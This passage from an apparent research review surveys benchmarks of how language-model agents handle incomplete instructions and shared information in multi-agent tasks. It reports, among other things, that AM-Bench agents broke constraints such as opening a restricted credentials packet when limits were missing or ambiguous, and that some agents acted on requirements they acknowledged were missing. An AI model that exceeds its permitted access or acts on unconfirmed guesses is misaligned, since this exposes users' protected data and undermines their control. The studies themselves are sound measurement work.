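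*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this design on 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, scheduling meetings and setting permissions on a shared directory. Each task has one full version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context means information such as which data source is authoritative, and constraints are limits on what the agent may open or do. In the full version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. When the goal is ambiguous, the agent must "pick a suitable summary" of the file, and when the goal is missing, the instruction gives the file's location but not what to do with it.

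In tests like this one, the instruction comes from a user. A subagent given an incomplete task by an orchestrator faces much the same choice, but it would be asking another model.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about every uncertainty would never finish anything. Asking pays when the error it is expected to prevent costs more than the question:

*p × h × C > q*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *h* is the chance that an answer would correct it, *C* is the loss from the error, and *q* is the loss from asking, including the delay, the extra computation and the interruption to whoever has to answer.

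Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent that replied "Confirmed" to "Schedule it for 2 PM" has a 30 per cent chance of having the wrong time zone, and that a missed meeting wastes 60 minutes. A question takes 2 minutes, and the other agent would give the right time zone 90 per cent of the time. Asking would then save 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 = 16.2 minutes on average, far more than the 2 minutes it takes. It would remain worthwhile until the chance of a wrong guess fell below about 4 per cent.

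However, the agent has to estimate *p* itself, and this agent would have put it at zero because it saw only one reading of "2 PM".

The formula also leaves out the harm a wrong answer can do. If the other agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the first agent always believes it, asking cuts the first agent's chance of error from 30 to 10 per cent. That still saves 12 minutes on average. But if the first agent's own guess had only a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, asking would double its chance of error and lose 3 minutes on average, in addition to the 2 spent on the question. An agent that believes every answer should therefore ask only when the answer is likely to be more reliable than its own guess.

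### What agents would gain from answers

AM-Bench measures how often agents ask and estimates how much the answers would help. The researchers tested five models from 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3), each in four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its context and carries out its tool calls. Each model attempted every version of every task three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and met every constraint in the full version, including any missing from the version it was given.

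Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the full version of the task. All figures in the table are percentages of runs.

| Gap in the instruction | Agent asked | Success | Estimated success with answers | Compliance | Estimated compliance with answers |
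|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | – | 98.7 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2 | 25.0 | 31.6 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| Missing goal | 31.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Missing context | 15.6 | 19.4 | 29.1 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| Missing constraints | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 9.4 |

The estimates are probably too high, because they are calculated as if every answer supplied everything that was missing, and they do not account for any rule the agent broke before it asked. Still, estimated success stays below 37 per cent in every damaged version, less than half the rate with full instructions, because in most runs the agent asked no question.

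The gain can be split into factors much like those in the formula. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8 per cent of runs, 95.2 per cent of those runs had failed, and the same agents would have succeeded in 80.3 per cent of the failed cases with full instructions. Multiplying these gives about 24 percentage points, nearly the whole estimated gain. When constraints were missing, agents would still have succeeded in 64.8 per cent of the failed cases with full instructions, so answers would often have helped. But agents asked in fewer than one run in twenty, and the estimated gain was only 3 points.

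Answering agents' questions would therefore recover a fair amount of unfinished work but prevent few violations. Agents tend to stop when a goal is missing, and asking is one way to continue, but a missing constraint doesn't stop them. When constraints were missing, agents completed the task in 77.5 per cent of runs, slightly more often than with full instructions, and broke at least one constraint in every completed run.

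The agents are not to blame for all of this, because they had little chance of noticing some of the gaps. In the full version of a meeting-scheduling task, the description of one restricted tool includes a warning that it "exposes protected credentials and is not needed". When constraints are missing, the tool is described only as providing the complete validation packet for the task, and the instruction encourages the agent to use any validation material that looks useful, so an agent that opens the packet is doing roughly what the instruction suggests.

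Ambiguous constraints are a better test of whether agents ask. In the ambiguous version of the scheduling task, the instruction still forbids retrieving clearly secret material, but the tool's description presents the packet as part of the final submission. An agent could notice this tension and ask about it. Across all the tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked in about 6 per cent of runs and broke a rule in more than half. The researchers advise users to state limits first, and this would also be good advice for an orchestrator.

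How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with damaged instructions, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5 and 10.7 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47 per cent of these runs in NullClaw and 3 per cent in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked about twice as often in OpenClaw as in NullClaw. So a rate measured in one harness may be a poor predictor of how often the same model would ask in another.

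### Failing to notice, and noticing without asking

An agent that doesn't ask may have failed to notice that the instruction was incomplete, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. The remedies would differ, since the first agent needs to get better at noticing missing information, while the second needs to ask about it. AM-Bench's main results can't distinguish the two cases because they show only whether the agent asked.

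The reasoning a model writes before it acts gives some evidence. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of tasks in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the record of earlier steps. They then prompted each model to write out its thinking and either act or ask the user a question.

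When the task was missing, GPT-5.6-Sol asked for it in 63 per cent of its responses in ScienceWorld, but in only 19 per cent in ALFWorld and 5 per cent in WebShop. The rest of the time it acted without asking. The other four models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and two older Qwen models) also acted without a task, in most cases more than 90 per cent of the time.

Some agents noticed that the instruction was incomplete but acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in WebShop, and for 920 of them it acknowledged in its written reasoning that the requirements were missing. A judge model found that all 920 actions depended on the missing details. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey curtains when it wrote that the user had not stated a goal. It then treated its own earlier guess as evidence of what the user wanted, reasoning that it would not have clicked on grey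 unless grey was a requirement, and bought the curtains.

Su and Cardie saw the same pattern in older chat models. But the method can only show that an agent noticed the missing task, not that it failed to notice. GPT-5.6-Sol mentioned the missing task in about 1 per cent of its WebShop actions, but it may have noticed without writing it down, since it returned very little reasoning (a median of 106 characters, against about 3,000 for DeepSeek).

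Models acted most readily when the situation suggested an obvious next step. For example, someone who has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe, whatever the task is. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of its responses when earlier steps pointed to a specific next action, and in 28.9 per cent when it still had to choose an object, place or procedure. This is worrying for handoffs, because an agent that takes over half-finished work will often see an obvious next step and may not check whether it serves the goal.

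A task description of "xxxx" is an extreme case, so Liu and colleagues also ran whole tasks with milder flaws in the instructions. In ALFWorld they cut "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". In ScienceWorld they removed rules such as how a substance's melting point determines which of two boxes to choose. In WebShop they added a second, conflicting size. The agent received the full original task if it asked about the missing requirement and an empty reply if it asked about something else.

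In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 84 per cent of episodes with the full task, 52 per cent with the damaged task when it could ask, and 35 per cent with the damaged task when it couldn't. When it could ask, it did so in 32 of 150 episodes and received the full task each time. It failed in 62 episodes where it could ask and where it succeeded with the full task. In 59 of these it never asked, and in some of those 59 it chose a box without asking for the missing rule.

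The same model never asked a question in ALFWorld, but it still succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes with the damaged task, compared with 95 per cent with the full one, presumably because "kettle shelf" is easy to interpret. Across all five models and three environments, the models asked nothing in 82 per cent of the 2,250 episodes in which the task was damaged and they had a chance to ask. Guessing was reasonable in many of those episodes, so the figure is not an error rate.

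Liu and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. Developers often fine-tune agents to predict the next action in recordings of tasks. If the earlier steps already make that action predictable, the model can learn it without using the task. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned seven open models of between 3 and 32 billion parameters, then swapped the task in the middle of a recording for one that made the next recorded action wrong. In 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment, the model chose the recorded action more often after fine-tuning than before. Ministral-8B's rate in ALFWorld rose from 6 to 55 per cent. The larger commercial models may not follow this pattern, because their training is different and the researchers could not examine it.

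Teaching a model to restate the task before acting did not solve the problem. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but it then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. So even word-for-word repetition, the strongest evidence of understanding on Clark and Schaefer's scale, doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow an instruction.

### Questions that miss the gap

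An agent can also notice a problem but ask about the wrong thing. The trials with damaged tasks can detect this, because the agent received the full task only if its question was relevant. In ScienceWorld, the small Qwen3-8B asked a question in 55 per cent of episodes but received the full task in only 13 per cent, and it did no better than when it couldn't ask. GPT-5.6-Sol asked less often, but it received the full task in every episode in which it asked.

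*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents ask about when gaps in the instructions arise more naturally. Nine models worked as web-browsing agents on 74 tasks, of which 38 required finding information and 36 required taking an action such as ordering food or sending an email. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, played users such as a retired person or a student. It rewrote each instruction in that user's words, often leaving things out, and answered up to five questions from the agent. The nine models' average task completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the users' versions.

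Omissions were concentrated in the information tasks, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 per cent) asked a question in more than 5 per cent of their runs on those tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash never asked. On action tasks, the share of runs with a question ranged from 2.8 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 53.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Many of these questions were requests for approval. Agents asked in 78 per cent of runs when the user wanted to review the work first, compared with 16 per cent when the user simply told them to act.

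The nine models asked 609 questions. Only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already said and 23 per cent were unrelated to any requirement. Models that asked more questions did not tend to ask better ones. GPT-6 Astra asked 158 questions, of which 15 per cent were about a missing requirement, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked 65, of which 42 per cent were. The two models therefore asked roughly the same number of questions about missing requirements.

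These percentages are approximate because GPT-5.6-terra also judged which requirements the user had mentioned. Two people checked its judgements and agreed with 85 and 88 per cent of them, but much of that agreement could be chance because the model had marked most requirements as mentioned.

Useful questions did not always lead to a better result. On information tasks, agents met the omitted requirement in 10 of the 33 cases (30 per cent) where they had asked about it. They met the same requirements 61 per cent of the time when the original instruction stated them. On action tasks, they met the omitted requirement in 14 of 20 cases (70 per cent) after asking.

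Even perfect questions would have prevented only some of the lower scores. Of the runs that scored lower than those with the original instruction, 17 per cent lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60 per cent, the agent tried but failed to meet a requirement the user had mentioned.

### The case against asking more

The evidence that telling agents to ask more often improves their results is weak. Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. The average number of steps per run rose by about a third, from 28 to 38.

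The extra question may have hurt performance when the instruction was already complete. Completion on action tasks with the original instruction fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks went from success to failure and one went from failure to success, which is too few to be certain. In all five new failures, the simulated user replied with a constraint that was not in the instruction, and the agent followed it. One constraint was a year for which the website had no data.

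These replies were part of a wider problem with the simulated user. In the main experiment, 78 per cent of its answers added details that were not in the task, and 9 per cent contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other runs in which the agent asked.

Real users would presumably know more about what they wanted, so the experiment probably understates the value of asking a person. It may represent agents asking each other more realistically. When a subagent asks an orchestrator for a missing detail, the answer comes from another language model, which may not have the detail either. If the orchestrator invents one, the subagent is worse off than before, because it now has what looks like confirmation.

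The researchers also compared runs in which a model asked a question with runs of the same task in which it didn't. Four models scored higher when they asked, and five scored lower. The differences ranged from +0.16 for Kimi K3 to −0.50 for Grok 4.6, although the Grok figure comes from only five tasks. This comparison can't show how asking affected the scores, since agents may have asked when the user's request was harder to understand. Agents also asked more often on tasks that they failed even with the original instruction, so asking may partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

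The results were more encouraging in the ScienceWorld trials, where being able to ask questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate by 17 points. In those trials, the answer to a relevant question always gave the complete and correct task. In PersonaCUABench, most questions did not address the missing information, and many answers contained invented details. This difference fits the formula, in which a question has little value if the answer is unlikely to help. Developers who train agents to ask will need to reward useful questions, because rewarding the number of questions could produce many more like GPT-6 Astra's.

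### When the agent that sees the gap is not the one that acts

In all these tests, a single agent received the instruction, noticed or missed the gap, and did the work. A chain of agents can divide these roles. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, a separate group from the AM-Bench researchers, tested two such chains in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Both were built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first, a planner turned a travel request into an itinerary and passed it to four agents that booked lodging, transport and the like. In the second, a parser turned a trading request into a structured order for two execution agents.

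The researchers wrote two ambiguous requests for each chain and ran each request three times. One travel request named a city that shares its name with other places, and one trading request was for "ARK funds" without specifying which ones. No agent was instructed to ask for clarification.

When GPT-4o received the requests on its own, it always asked for clarification. In the chains, the planner and the parser never did. The planner settled on one Springfield without checking, and in another run it invented a connection between Rhode Island and the Greek island of Rhodes. The parser turned "ARK funds" into specific funds and a trade of unspecified type into a buy order. The booking and execution agents also never asked in the two conditions where the researchers scored them. The researchers did not score them in the other two because the messages these agents received contained too little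 information to detect the ambiguity.

The planner saw the user's ambiguous words, but its job was to produce an itinerary. Once it had guessed which Springfield the user meant, the guess looked like any other fact in its message. The booking agents, whose reservations would commit the user, might therefore see no sign of the ambiguity. The mistake could also do more harm at this stage, since four agents could now make reservations in the wrong city.

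The parser in the trading chain also had no direct way to ask the user a question. It sent messages only to the execution agents, and only they replied to the user. Each agent could speak once, so an execution agent would have had to pass on the parser's question instead of placing the order. In terms of the formula, this makes asking harder for the parser, the only agent sure to have the original request.

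The experiment doesn't prove that joining a chain caused the agents to stop asking, because their instructions alone could have had that effect. The planner and the parser had instructions for a specific job, while the model on its own received the request directly. Giving one agent the planner's instructions, with no other agents involved, would show whether the instructions alone suppress questions. The experiment also included only 12 runs with chains, all with a model about two years older than those in PersonaCUABench.

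Huang and colleagues list a separate risk, semantic drift in sequential handoffs, in which meaning becomes distorted as it passes through several agents. This can happen even when the original instruction is unambiguous. If each agent sees only what the previous one wrote, an agent late in the chain may receive a clear and complete message that no longer means what the user meant. That agent sees nothing missing, so it has no reason to ask, and an earlier agent that still has the original wording may never see the altered version.

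## Games in which each agent holds part of the information

In these games, each agent receives part of a puzzle, and they have to talk to solve it. Each part contains private information, meaning task-relevant information that only one agent has. The other agent always has the missing information, whereas an agent given an incomplete instruction may have nobody to ask who knows the answer. The researchers built the puzzle, so they know the solution and can score thousands of conversations automatically.

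A pair might still fail because the model is bad at that kind of puzzle. To rule this out, researchers also give a single agent the whole task and all the information as a solo baseline. If one agent solves the puzzle easily but two copies of the same model do not, lack of skill at the puzzle can't explain the difference.

### Two agents in one maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, the newest from 2025, on 6-by-6 mazes in which about 30 per cent of the cells were walls. Each agent in a pair received a copy with about half the cells hidden, and together the two copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move before making it, and a step into a wall ended the game. Otherwise they could talk however they liked, for up to 50 turns.

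Since the agents could describe moves in any way, another model, GPT-4.1, read each transcript and extracted the moves the agents had agreed on. The researchers then tried those moves under many coordinate systems and kept the most favourable reading. The main score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and *b* is the distance remaining when the agents stop. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

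There were two solo conditions. In one, a single agent saw the whole map, and in the other it saw both half-maps. If *F*, *D* and *P* are the scores with the full map, with both half-maps, and as a pair, the total loss splits into two parts:

*F* − *P* = (*F* − *D*) + (*D* − *P*)

The first part is the drop in performance from having to combine two half-maps, even without any conversation. The second is the further drop from having to combine them with a partner. With the full map, about half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did even worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The table gives results for some of these pairs.

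| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Average score | Mazes completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82 |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23 |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5 |

GPT-5 is the important exception. It did almost as well in a pair as alone, even on 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 grids, and Davidson and colleagues attribute its few failures on the 6 by 6 grid to how the transcripts were read. So splitting the map does not make the gap unavoidable.

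The researchers suspect that distillation, training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, damages collaboration in particular. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both did far worse in pairs than the large models in their families, while Grok-3-mini, which xAI reportedly did not distil, easily beat the larger Grok 3. However, the effects of distillation and size are hard to separate. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers also class as distilled, scored 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 did badly even though they were not distilled.

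The second part of the loss also has causes other than failed grounding. The solo agent planned its whole route at once and had a chance to review it, while a pair had to keep track of its position through a conversation of 20 to 40 messages. A closer control would be one agent that holds both half-maps and moves a step at a time. The instructions also told every agent that the game was timed and that it should hurry. This pressure could have harmed the pairs more, since a solo agent has nobody to check with.

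### How two agents swapped rows and columns

A conversation between two copies of Grok 3 shows how a misunderstanding can survive an apparently careful check. The first agent listed the cells it could see as coordinates, with the row first, but didn't mention that this was its convention. The second agent listed its own cells with the column first. Two cells next to the start caused the trouble:

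| Cell | First agent's map | Second agent's map | First agent's name for it | Second agent's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | Open | Hidden | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| Below the start | Hidden | Wall | (2,1) | (1,2) |

The first agent suggested moving right to (1,2), which was open. The second agent objected that its map had a wall there, but the wall on its map was actually at (2,1), directly below the start. It then proposed moving down to (2,1) because the first agent had mistakenly listed that cell as clear without being able to see it. The first agent dropped its own suggestion and called the move down safe, although it led into the wall.

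Both agents had stated where the start and the goal were, and their statements matched. But the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), two of the few cells whose coordinates stay the same when row and column are swapped. The match therefore could not reveal the error. Saying "The cell to the right of the start is (1,2)" would have revealed it.

The agents then had another chance to notice a misunderstanding. The first agent saw an open cell at what it called (1,2), but its partner reported a wall there. Both maps showed the same maze, so either one agent was mistaken or they were talking about different cells. In Clark and Schaefer's recording about who "evaluates" a property, a similar answer was enough for the speaker to realise that the listener had misunderstood. Here the first agent noticed the conflict but explained it away with a rule that a wall on either map blocks the path, and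 apologised for its suggestion.

This single conversation was chosen as an illustration, and other pairs did better. When Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that a cell was a wall, Grok-3-mini pointed out that the map Gemini had shared showed a path there. Gemini checked and admitted misreading its own map, and the two went on. Grok-3-mini succeeded because it questioned the contradiction instead of choosing the more cautious report.

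### Why the opening message matters

Pairs that did well tended to agree on shared terms at the start. In one game, o3 opened by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner. It then listed its whole map, asked about two specific hidden cells, and asked where its partner was. In another game, GPT-4.1-mini opened by explaining a few symbols and mentioning the two cells next to the start, but it offered no coordinate system and did not share the rest of its map.

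The agent that speaks first therefore has a large influence. When o3 opened a game with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 on average, but when GPT-4.1-mini opened, they scored 0.62. In one game that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's style. It still proposed coordinates, but it planned one move at a time and no longer tried to establish the whole map. A capable agent can apparently adopt its partner's poor approach instead of correcting it.

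Davidson and colleagues used this to improve the weaker models. In their method, relay inference, o3 starts the game with a weak model, and then a second copy of the weak model replaces o3 and finishes the game. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When it wrote that message, o3 had seen only its own half of the map, so it could not have given away the route. Relay inference is itself a handoff, and it works partly because the new agent inherits the whole conversation, including the coordinate system. When two weak models started and o3 came in later, o3 helped less the longer they had been talking.

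To test the link between grounding and success more widely, the researchers had two models label conversations from 53 pairings. A pair earned points if each agent established the start and goal, shared its map and merged the two maps, with extra points for merging early. Pairings with higher grounding scores did better in the maze (correlation 0.69). Planning several moves ahead also helped, but only for pairs that had taken these steps, presumably because an agent can't plan a route through cells it knows nothing about.

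These are correlations, although the researchers controlled for the strength of the models, among other things. Like other counts of grounding acts, the score doesn't show whether those acts worked. The two Grok 3 agents shared their maps and agreed on the start and goal, so they would probably have earned several points even though they misunderstood each other. Some checking was also useless, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck asking its partner to confirm the previous move instead of proposing the next one.

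A later version of the maze game suggests that small models still had this problem in 2026. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its partner's full response. Both models they tested this way, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, solved almost no mazes, though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent when it had the whole map. The results aren't directly comparable with those from the original game because the scoring was stricter, counting a maze only if the model got every move right.

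The same study found that agents did better when they sent only a probability for each possible move and the researchers corrected these probabilities using results from other mazes. But this gain is weak evidence of mutual understanding, because the correct move in these mazes was down or right 97 per cent of the time, and for GPT-5.4-nano a rule against moving up or left worked about as well as the correction.

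### Why extra turns should not lower a score

Pairs in the maze game can talk as much as they like within 50 turns, so it is hard to tell whether the conversation itself helps. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this, based on the number of messages a game needs, or its level of interactivity. A game is level *k* if the players have some way of achieving an average score above *c* with *k* messages, given that one player must provide the answer and each message is limited to *n* tokens (words or pieces of words).

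- At level 0, the answering player needs no help.
- At level 1, one message from the partner is enough. For example, the partner has a picture and only has to name the main object in it.
- At level 2, the answering player has to speak first, because the partner doesn't know what matters. If the question is whose picture has more beads, the player asks "how many beads?" and the partner replies "three".
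- At level 3, the partner might list what it has, the player pick out the items that look relevant, and the partner then describe those in detail.

A game at one level also belongs to every higher level, since players can ignore extra messages. The useful games for this purpose are those that players can solve in *k* messages but not in *k* − 1. Message length must be limited, because otherwise a partner could often describe everything it has in one message and no one would need to ask anything. The level also depends on the players, since better players may need fewer messages.

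Eisenstein and colleagues therefore gave each player a fixed budget of 128 tokens and varied only how many messages the players could split it into. With two turns, each player sent one message of up to 128 tokens, so one player summarised its information and the other answered immediately. With 16 turns, each player could send eight messages of up to 16 tokens.

More turns should never hurt. Players with 16 turns can cut their long messages into pieces, send them one after another, and ignore whatever comes in between. If *S*(*t*) is the best score that players can reach with *t* turns, then

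*S*(2) ≤ *S*(4) ≤ *S*(8) ≤ *S*(16).

Players who can respond to each other should do better than this, because they can stop describing things their partner doesn't need. The inequality applies to the best possible play. If a model's actual score falls as the number of turns rises, it is using the conversation less well than players who read out a prepared message in instalments.

### Stopping early and guessing

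Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o, and two small open models, Qwen-VL8B and Gemma3-12B, played five games with 1,000 examples each. In one game, the two players saw different positions from the same chess game and had to decide which came first. In another, each player saw one of two photographs, and they had to answer a question about both. In two more, one player had to pick out the image its partner was describing, from photographs in one game and geometric shapes in the other. In the last, each player had a list of people, and they had to find the one person on both lists.

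In most cases, scores stayed flat or fell as the number of turns increased. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before each message, it scored 61.5 per cent with two turns and 58.8 per cent with 16 on the questions about two photographs. Without that reasoning, it improved from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent, so conversation may partly substitute for private reasoning. When players had to pick out an image, every model got worse with more turns. Newer Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, showed similar trends.

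The image games went wrong mainly because the players stopped too soon. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average when identifying photographs, or less than 64 of a possible 256 tokens. The guessing player was instructed that asking was better than guessing wrongly, but it usually guessed after one or two short descriptions. This is overconfident uptake in a setting where asking another question had almost no downside.

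The exception was the game with lists of people, where scores rose a good deal with the number of turns. But the players mostly named one person after another until they happened on a match. A program that proposed people at random improved in much the same way, and with 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. In one successful game, Gemini 2.5 Flash selected a woman named Isabella after its partner mentioned her name, employer, star sign and favourite musician. It never checked her allergies, which also had to match, so it was right partly by luck.

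A better strategy would be to ask about a feature that splits the list, such as how many people work at each company. The researchers note that people also find it hard to find a good strategy for this game, so poor results don't necessarily show a difference between models and people.

In an earlier experiment with the same sets of images, human pairs succeeded at identifying photographs between 86 and 91 per cent of the time, better than any of the models. The comparison is rough because the people were speaking, had no limit on words or turns, and tried to finish as many rounds as they could in five minutes. They also had to choose among more images, which made their task harder, but they didn't have to consider that none might match.

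Human and model conversations probably differed little in length, although Eisenstein and colleagues also conclude that people were much more economical. Human pairs used about 60 words per conversation, or roughly 80 tokens, and in nearly every condition each model used fewer than 50 tokens, or fewer than 100 per pair. The differences in accuracy and turn-taking are more convincing. People took about five or six short turns, while the models often took two or three.

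### Whether agents agree too readily

Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the other party whatever the evidence, might explain why agents fail. The first Grok 3 agent, which gave up a correct observation and apologised, seems to fit this explanation. The chess game allows a test of it, because players sometimes suggested an answer before formally giving one, and their partners could accept or reject the suggestion.

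Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, the two models that often did this, accepted correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones. Of the suggestions Flash accepted, 90 per cent were correct, compared with 83 per cent of its final answers overall. For Pro, the figures were 95 and 91 per cent. So the agents were using their own boards to judge their partner's suggestions, and sycophancy can't fully explain their failures.

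When the first agent's suggestion was wrong, the Pro model accepted it about as often as expected by chance, and the Flash model accepted it more often. Overall scores hardly suffered because most suggestions were right, but they might suffer more in tasks where the first agent is wrong more often. These findings also come from one family of models and a game with only two possible answers.

The models were also sycophantic in style. In one chess game, Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for misspeaking about a bishop and then repeated exactly what it had just said.

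### Recovering from a wrong path

Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied repair directly in *Communicating about Space*. Two agents saw pictures of the same room from different positions. One had a multiple-choice question, such as how many shelves the room contained, and could exchange up to ten rounds of messages with the other before answering. To avoid counting a shelf twice, the agents had to work out whether they were both seeing the same one.

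Here too, models scored lower when two agents had to talk to each other. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning answered 78 per cent of questions correctly when one agent had both pictures, and 68 per cent when two agents had one each. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 65 to 53 per cent. On a subset of 250 questions, human pairs answered 95 per cent correctly and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, 72 per cent.

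The researchers then measured how often pairs recovered from mistaken reasoning. A judge model, given each conversation, both pictures and the correct answer, assessed whether the pair had followed a mistaken line of reasoning and whether it had recovered. Human pairs recovered in 79 per cent of such cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 28 per cent, and Qwen3-VL-32B in 8 per cent.

This repair rate counts recoveries, not apologies or offers to double-check, but it is not independent of accuracy. The judge had the right answer, and its instructions linked an uncorrected mistake to a wrong final answer, so a more accurate pair will tend to score higher on repair. The human figure also rests on few conversations. Human pairs got only about 12 of the 250 questions wrong, so if each uncorrected mistake led to a wrong answer, at most about 60 human conversations contained a mistaken line of reasoning.

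The researchers also read 150 failed conversations between Gemini 3 Pro agents and classified the errors. About 46 per cent were failures to match objects across the two views, in which the agents gave a description that fitted several objects, took two objects for one, or took one object for two. About 20 per cent were perceptual mistakes, and the remaining 34 per cent were mistakes about the room's layout. Better conversation would not fix all of these errors. Even the best models did little better than guessing when asked whether a floor plan was correct, and reasoning before each message did not help.

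Human pairs mentioned several objects at first, settled on a few that both could see, and then described everything else in relation to those. Gemini agents kept bringing up new objects throughout. Human pairs used about 200 words per conversation, while the models averaged about 440, so the models wrote enough that they could have checked their understanding.

### Facts that nobody mentions

In the maze and the room, the agents know that their partner sees something different, but agents at work may not. HiddenBench, the test of group decisions used in *Illusion of Alignment*, gives agents some shared facts and some of their own without telling them that their information differs. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built the benchmark's 65 tasks on an experiment that psychologists have used with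 human groups since the 1980s. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that agents hold individually.

In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. North Hill looks like the worst choice, though it also has a driveway. Each agent then has one more fact:

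- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

These facts hardly matter separately, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel. An agent that knows about the dam has little reason to mention it unless it also knows how high the river is, so being willing to share relevant information isn't enough. One of the agents has to ask what the others know, or each has to mention facts whose importance it can't yet see.

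Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67 per cent, but a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the facts scored 98 per cent. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

People find this hard too. On three of the tasks, human groups' scores rose from 13 per cent before discussion to 39 per cent after it, while people who had all the facts scored 60 per cent. Scores for GPT-4.1 agents rose from 1 to 23 per cent, compared with 73 per cent when they had all the facts. After discussion, the model groups were therefore 50 percentage points below their full-information score, and the human groups were 21 points below theirs.

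Li, Naito and Shirado traced the agents' failures to unshared information by having the software attach everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 4 to 93 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17 to 98 per cent, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Full disclosure would fix the evacuation problem, but it would not fix the swapped coordinates in the Grok 3 conversation, where both agents laid out their maps and still misunderstood each other.

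Telling agents to share all their information helped less than having the software share it. On the three tasks used with people, this instruction raised GPT-4.1's score from about 23 to 47 per cent, and telling the agents that their information differed raised it to 37 per cent. Longer discussions did not clearly help. The score was 23 per cent after 15 rounds and 13 per cent after 20, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

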